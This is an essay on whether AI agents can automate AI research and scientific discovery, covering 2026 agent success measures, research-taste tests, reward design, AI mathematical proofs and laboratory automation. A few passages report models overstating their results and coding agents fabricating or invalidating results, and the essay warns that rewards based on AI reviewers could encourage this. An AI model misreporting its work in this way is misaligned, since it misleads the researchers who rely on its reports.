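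For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcomes were uncertain. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Research is especially likely to produce uncertain cases, because people may not know for months whether an analysis was right or an experiment was worth running. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better delegation could explain part of the rise. If researchers gave better agents harder tasks, the rise could instead understate the agents' improvement.

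Anthropic's measure, by which Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development work, has a similar weakness. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), it depends partly on Claude's own ratings, and "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A program can test serving code, but the code is still hard to write because it has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on particular hardware. The coding tasks may also have been longer.

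In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

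Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out in a forum comment, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, that the number of experiments per researcher in OpenAI's charts had nearly levelled off, although researchers' use of agents had grown roughly tenfold since July. The agents may be making each experiment better, but a shortage of chips for running experiments would produce the same pattern.

### Agents that finish the engineering and fail the research

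*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do a whole research project. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agent could not find the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it can handle. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for chips and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

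They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, so even specialists had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

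The agents' judgment was much worse. They started with hypotheses similar to the human authors', but gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

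Both agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the problems that the experts later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to start again with a better design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although neither paper met its agent's standard for acceptance.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, so the result does not depend on one model, though better models have come out since.

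Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), published in October, describes a narrower test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that had already been exposed to the human method did better but still fell short of it, which suggests that part of the difficulty was getting the idea to work.

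### Better experiments than the experts'

*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn, also from October 2026, reports very different results. In each of its eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designs experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model draws the conclusions, so the test measures the choice of experiments more than programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning that it made the same progress with about 43% as much computing power. Models' efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

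Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the other two tests, but that is probably only part of the explanation. At that rate of doubling, models would have matched the best experts about 3.6 months before Opus 5.5, close to when Kirgis and colleagues ran their agents. So a model may well have chosen experiments about as efficiently as an expert and still failed to produce a publishable paper.

The tests require different kinds of judgment. *TasteVal* gives the model a worthwhile question, and the model can use the results of each experiment to design the next. An agent in the Kirgis test also had to decide whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or only that the experiment was too small, and whether the final answer was good enough. Epoch AI's test had a clear goal and a measurable gain, but an incomplete version of a new method may produce no improvement to build on. Research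 taste therefore seems to be several skills, and the models' lead in one is weak evidence about the others.

### Why research taste is hard to reward

Engineering mistakes usually show up within minutes, when the program crashes, a test fails or the training run slows down, so reinforcement learning gets plenty of clear feedback.

Feedback on an idea is slower and much noisier. Suppose a new training method improves a model's score by one point on average, but scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points. The difference between one run with the method and one without it has a standard deviation of 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points, so the better method will score lower about 36% of the time. With 16 runs of each kind, this falls to about 8%, but the test takes 16 times as much compute. An agent that rejects ideas after one small experiment, as the agents in the Kirgis test tended to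 do, will reject many good ones. A training process that rewards agents on the same evidence will often reinforce the wrong choices.

Reinforcement learning can cope with noisy rewards if it has enough of them, but whole research projects are too expensive to run that many times. The usual method compares perhaps 16 attempts at each problem. With the budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, 16 attempts at one question could cost $48,000, not counting chips. Experts might also spend days grading each paper, whereas a program can test 16 pieces of code in minutes.

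Expert graders also disagree. In 2014 and 2021 the AI conference NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. A reward based on such reviews would depend heavily on which reviewers a paper got.

AI reviewers are cheaper, but a paper can read well even if nobody ran its experiments as described. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of tasks. Training that rewarded papers for impressing an AI reviewer could easily encourage this. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their test, and were surprised by how readily the agents gave up impressive claims that didn't hold up. But nobody was training those agents to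 win the reviewers' approval, so the result gives little assurance about agents trained that way.

One partial solution is to break the judgment into smaller questions. In *Into the Unknown*, a scientist chooses the research direction and sets criteria for a good answer, and these criteria become a list of detailed grading questions. This makes the reward more precise, but much of the taste still comes from the scientist's choices.

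### Will engineering come first?

These difficulties support the view that reinforcement learning will automate the engineering in AI research before it automates the choice of ideas. The Kirgis test and the complaints of OpenAI's researchers both fit this view very well. If this view is right, research will speed up until it is limited by the small number of people with good judgment or by the supply of chips for testing their ideas.

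*TasteVal* is the best evidence against a long gap between the two. Efficiency would be unlikely to double every three months if training barely affected the skill. Models can pick up some taste from pretraining, which includes many papers in which researchers explain their choices. They may also learn habits from short experiments that carry over to longer ones, as Cotra thought possible for other skills. Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that agents are already useful for ideas as well as code, though it is unclear how much Codex helped.

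The AI reviewers in the Kirgis test suggest another possible route. They noticed flaws that the agents failed to avoid, which Kirgis and colleagues call a generator-verifier gap. If AI can judge research better than it can produce it, developers could use its judgments as a reward to train it to do better research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A more convincing test would mix strong and weak papers and check whether the reviewers could tell them apart.

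AI development may also need less taste than academic research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily improving results on well-defined measures. If most of it comes from steady improvement, agents could greatly speed up AI development while still writing papers that deserve rejection. This is close to Patel's argument that trying many combinations of known ideas may be enough.

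The engineering-first view still seems more likely to be right, because it explains why agents fail at whole projects even though they can carry out almost every step. But the evidence supports only the order of events, and the gap between them could be months or many years.

### Prospects for March 2028

In its September report, OpenAI describes the system it wants by March 2028 as one that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. This is weaker than the system Harvey described in 2025, which would handle entire projects autonomously, and weaker than a Superhuman AI Researcher. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, before OpenAI's public date for its easier milestone. OpenAI chose that date in 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic.

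OpenAI's success rates suggest a slower pace. On curves fitted to them, the task length at which agents succeed half the time grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, doubling about every five months. If that continued, it would reach about 23 hours, or three working days, by March 2028. If it doubled every 3.6 months, as horizons on METR's tasks have, it would reach a little over seven working days by then. In either case, an agent would be comparable to a good intern, but not close to someone who can run a project for months. The calculation relies on only four success rates and assumes a steady pace, so faster progress from AI-assisted research could easily overturn it. Still, it shows that OpenAI needs either such an acceleration or a generous definition of an automated researcher to meet its date.

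The company may also choose to slow down. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, around the time of the September announcement, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI says it will slow or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough.

If OpenAI announces an automated researcher in 2028, outsiders could check the claim by repeating the Kirgis test with a larger set of unpublished questions and graders who do not know which papers AI wrote. If most of the AI papers passed, that would be much better evidence than the usage figures OpenAI offered for its intern. A stricter test would also have the system choose the questions.

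## Forecasts of autonomous discovery in mathematics and natural science

An automated AI researcher would run its experiments on computers. Other forecasts concern mathematics, which needs no experiments, and natural science, where an experiment can take days or years. In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that most forecasters had expected to stay open for decades, but its laboratory results have been much more modest.

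### Four predictions and their milestones

The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano set the most distant date, 2050, but as a goal with no probability attached. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, called speeding up scientific discovery one of the most important human endeavours. Sony AI's *Dr. Hiroaki Kitano’s Vision Behind a New Grand Challenge* (2021) describes the aim as a highly autonomous system whose work is indistinguishable from that of the best human scientists. In slides for the US National Academies, Kitano wrote that AI should make discoveries worth a Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine by 2050. He also described a harder test, in which the Nobel Committee gives an AI system the prize without noticing that it is not a person. These milestones could be decades apart, because the committee often waits 20 years or more to honour a discovery.

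Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that AGI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. His standard for AGI is unusually high. In an interview that January, he said AGI should be able to invent its own scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. For example, it should be able to invent a game like Go or arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew. In the same interview he put AGI three to five years away, though he listed planning and long-term memory among the missing abilities. Researchers had worked on some of these problems for decades, so his short forecast needed more explanation than he gave.

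OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of significant ones from 2028, but the company did not define either kind.

*Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes Amodei's prediction that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, this "compressed 21st century" would include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. The five to ten years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei (2026) wrote in *the adolescence of technology* could be as little as one or two years away or considerably further. If it arrived in 2027 or 2028, the compressed century would end between 2032 and 2038.

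| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitano | Discoveries worth a Nobel Prize in medicine | 2050 (a goal) | Not yet |
| Hassabis | AGI that forms its own hypotheses | 50% by 2030 | Not yet |
| OpenAI | Very small discoveries | 2026 | Exceeded in mathematics |
| OpenAI | More significant discoveries | 2028 and beyond | Reached early in mathematics |
| Amodei | 50–100 years of biology | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Probably not started |

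### Why checkable fields came first

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step against fixed logical rules. The check is usually fast and exact and takes very little computation, so a developer can use it as a reward millions of times. A chemist who wants to know whether a reaction works has to run it, perhaps several times, and may still misread the result.

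AlphaProof, DeepMind's Olympiad system, shows how such a checker can train a model. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in November 2025:

1. DeepMind pretrained a network on code and mathematics, then trained it on proofs that people had written in Lean. It learned to suggest the next step of a proof, called a tactic.
2. A language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.
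3. For each statement, the network proposed tactics and a search explored the most promising ones. Lean applied each tactic and returned whatever remained to be proved.
4. When nothing remained, the proof was complete. Each tactic cost one point of reward, so shorter proofs scored higher.
5. Training on the results made useful tactics more likely and improved the network's estimate of how far it was from a finished proof. The better network could then prove harder statements, which supplied new training data.

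For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants and trained on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem it solved, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

A checker is also useful after training. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarises work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which language models proposed proof strategies and Lean verified the steps. The system solved nine open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

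### AlphaEvolve and evolutionary search

Not every success in a checkable field is due to reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by evolutionary search. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and proposes changes to them. An evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and the system keeps a varied set of good ones to put in later prompts. The language model's weights stay fixed, so the search produces a better program but does not make the model better at the next problem. AlphaProof's weights, by contrast, change with each round of proofs.

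According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but the advantage was in getting so many at once.

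The distinction is not sharp, because developers trained the language models inside AlphaEvolve partly by reinforcement learning. Still, AlphaEvolve is only partial evidence for a forecast based on reinforcement learning.

### Navier–Stokes in September

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until it is long and thin, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

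Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI and a rival team both relied heavily on earlier work by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The pair had built blow-ups by combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, but the combined layers needed a force too rough to satisfy the prize rules. According to the article, the remaining hurdle was making the force smooth.

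OpenAI's staff also steered the run. They began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Such a rumour is useful because it suggests that current methods can reach the answer. The staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, some looking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a blow-up. They also added easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these, on fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them this solution, and used the coding agent Codex to pass the best ideas from each group to the rest.

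The successful group had about 10,000 agents. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents launched, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. The agents used about 130 billion tokens on the problem, or roughly 13 million each. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

OpenAI disclosed that the model had been in training since 28 August and that the agents switched to a further trained version during the run, but it did not describe the training tasks, the rewards or the amount of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning probably mattered a lot, since developers now rely heavily on verifiable rewards, but outsiders cannot measure how much it contributed.

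The importance of the human hints is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year on closely related problems with the help of language models. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI turned to the outside force, a part of the problem that researchers often ignore, after learning of the pair's work. It also reported that OpenAI denied all the allegations. In its September account, OpenAI wrote that its researchers and agents had seen none of the work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Live Science later reported OpenAI's position that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

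If Buckmaster is right, the agents received a valuable hint about where to look. They would still have found a proof that nobody had, but the result would be weaker evidence that AI can choose its own approach.

### The Riemann hypothesis in November

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, have real part ½. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

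Before this work, over the summer, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

Alpöge's proof involved more human guidance. His published timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that it starts with a result OpenAI had just announced. Alpöge chose to adapt Stepanov's method, which proves a similar statement for certain curves using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this, so Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. A sum over numbers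 up to X would use √X links, or 1,000 for numbers up to a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Alpöge published no conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Lean archive has about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), volunteers certified that the archive compiles, that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. The proof is correct, but nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain it from beginning to end.

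Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observed that the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the magazine's contrast with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. Claude therefore probably worked less autonomously than OpenAI's agents, even though the problem was more famous. Alpöge's announcement does not describe how Anthropic trained the model.

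### What the proofs did to the forecasts

Few people had expected the proof so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year. Forecasts on the site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s as recently as July and to 2035 a week before the announcement. AI researchers' median date for solving a problem of this kind had been about 2054. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted such progress. Todd recalls that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

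Forecasters may now be overcorrecting. Within a week, a prediction market's probability that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz called that an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low. A proof of one hard problem is weak evidence about the difficulty of another, particularly when nobody understands the proof.

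OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries was much too cautious for mathematics, since within a year the company had solved one of the field's most famous problems. This work does not meet Hassabis's milestone, because people had posed both questions long before. Claude's summer result is a small step toward that milestone, since Claude made progress on a related problem when the assigned one proved too hard, but it is still far from a discovery like relativity.

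### Feedback from a laboratory

Suppose a company has 100 robots, each running experiments that take two days. In a year, they complete

100 × 365 ÷ 2 = 18,250 trials.

At 18,250 trials a year, the robots would need about 5,500 years to match AlphaProof's hundred million proofs. A single processor that simulates an experiment in one second completes 86,400 in a day, nearly five times as many as the robots complete in a year.

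Training would use up these trials quickly. If the learner makes 16 attempts at each problem, as language models often do in reinforcement learning, the robots can cover only about 1,140 problems a year. Running each attempt three times to reduce noise cuts that to about 380.

Comparing proof attempts with laboratory experiments by number alone somewhat understates the value of experiments. A proof attempt yields little more than a pass or a fail, whereas one experiment can measure thousands of genes. Simulators can also misrepresent nature in ways that real experiments can't. But mathematics allows far more attempts, which matters greatly for a method that learns from very large numbers of them.

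Ten thousand robots would complete 1.8 million trials a year, but there would still be time for only about 182 rounds in which each experiment builds on the one before. More robots would therefore help a lot with screening a long list of candidate drugs, but much less with working out a mechanism, where each result determines what to test next.

### What AI systems have done in laboratories

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported the experiment closest to this arithmetic in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, robots in Ginkgo's laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein from $698 to $422 a gram, about 40%. The problem was close to an ideal case, with a numerical goal, quick reactions and thousands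 of tests in parallel. The companies demonstrated the method on only one protein, and people still handled reagents and supervised the work. GPT-5 learned from the data in its context, so the experiment doesn't show that laboratory results can train a model's weights.

Other systems leave the physical work to people. In May 2025 the non-profit FutureHouse described Robin, a group of agents that proposed drugs for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People tested the drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the results and proposed more. It settled on ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months. Robin automated most of the cycle of forming hypotheses and testing them against data, but a drug that works on cells in a dish is still far from being a proven treatment.

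Kosmos, which FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific released that November, works on data that people supply. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes some 42,000 lines of analysis code. Scientists who checked a sample of its statements judged 79% accurate, including about 86% of those based on data analysis but only 58% of those that combined and interpreted findings. Similarly, agents in automated AI research do the technical work much better than they interpret the results.

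Automated judgment can fail in the laboratory as well. In 2023 the A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes inorganic materials with robots, tested 355 recipes in 17 days. Its developers first reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists then argued that it had misread X-ray data and made no new materials. Reinforcement learning based on the same analysis would have rewarded mistakes. Lean's kernel rules out nearly all errors of this kind in mathematics.

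### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that the new system's function was still unknown. It also reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude.

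Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. Both accounts could be true, since two groups searching the same public databases for unusual enzymes may well find the same one. The dispute resembles the argument over Google's AI co-scientist. In 2025, that system took two days to propose an explanation of how certain bacterial elements spread, which a team at Imperial College London had spent years reaching. New Scientist reported that the system had received an earlier paper by the team containing an important part of the answer.

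The agents finished the database work in less than a day. Finding out what the enzymes do requires experiments, and weeks after the announcement nobody knew the answer.

### Can anything remove the delay?

Some researchers hope to replace most experiments with simulation, as in Silver and Sutton's example of testing new materials. If such simulators become accurate, natural science could follow mathematics quickly, and Hassabis's date of 2030 would look reasonable for the fields that have them. But building an accurate simulator can require decades of experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes very accurately because it learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over half a century. No comparable dataset exists for how a whole cell, let alone a patient, responds to a drug.

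Models might also bring enough knowledge from their training to need few experiments. If a well-informed model needed only a tenth as many trials as a poorly informed one, the 100 robots would do the work of 1,000. Even 1,000 would be far too few to train a model from scratch, but a model that had learned to reason elsewhere might not need laboratory training at all. Amodei's forecast depends on something like this. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", but Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. This is still the most promising of the three routes, since the systems that have produced laboratory results so far all started from pretrained knowledge.

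Parallel laboratories are the most predictable solution, because companies already know how to build them. But they are slow and expensive to build, and they cannot make cells divide faster. If progress depends mainly on them, forecasts for biology should follow construction schedules and move well into the 2030s, regardless of progress in mathematics.

Medicines must also be tested in people, a delay that none of these would remove. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test. If AI cuts discovery to six months, the total falls from 12 years to 7.5, only 1.6 times as fast. Amodei's tenfold speed-up would require the whole process to take about 14 months. A drug with twice the effect can be tested on about a quarter as many patients, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect. Covid-19 vaccines went from a genetic sequence to emergency approval in about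 11 months, although they drew on years of earlier research and infections were common enough for the trials to get results quickly. But a trial that measures five-year survival still takes five years, unless doctors and regulators accept an earlier sign that the drug works.

Significant AI discoveries by 2028 look likely in areas such as protein design and materials, where tests are quick or simulators are good. Amodei's forecast of five to ten years looks too short for most of medicine, even if powerful AI arrives as soon as he thinks it might. Kitano's date of 2050 for a discovery worth a Nobel Prize now looks cautious, because it leaves more than 20 years for slow experiments to finish. AI may never pass his stricter test, because a committee awarding a prize in 2050 will almost certainly ask how much of the work AI did.
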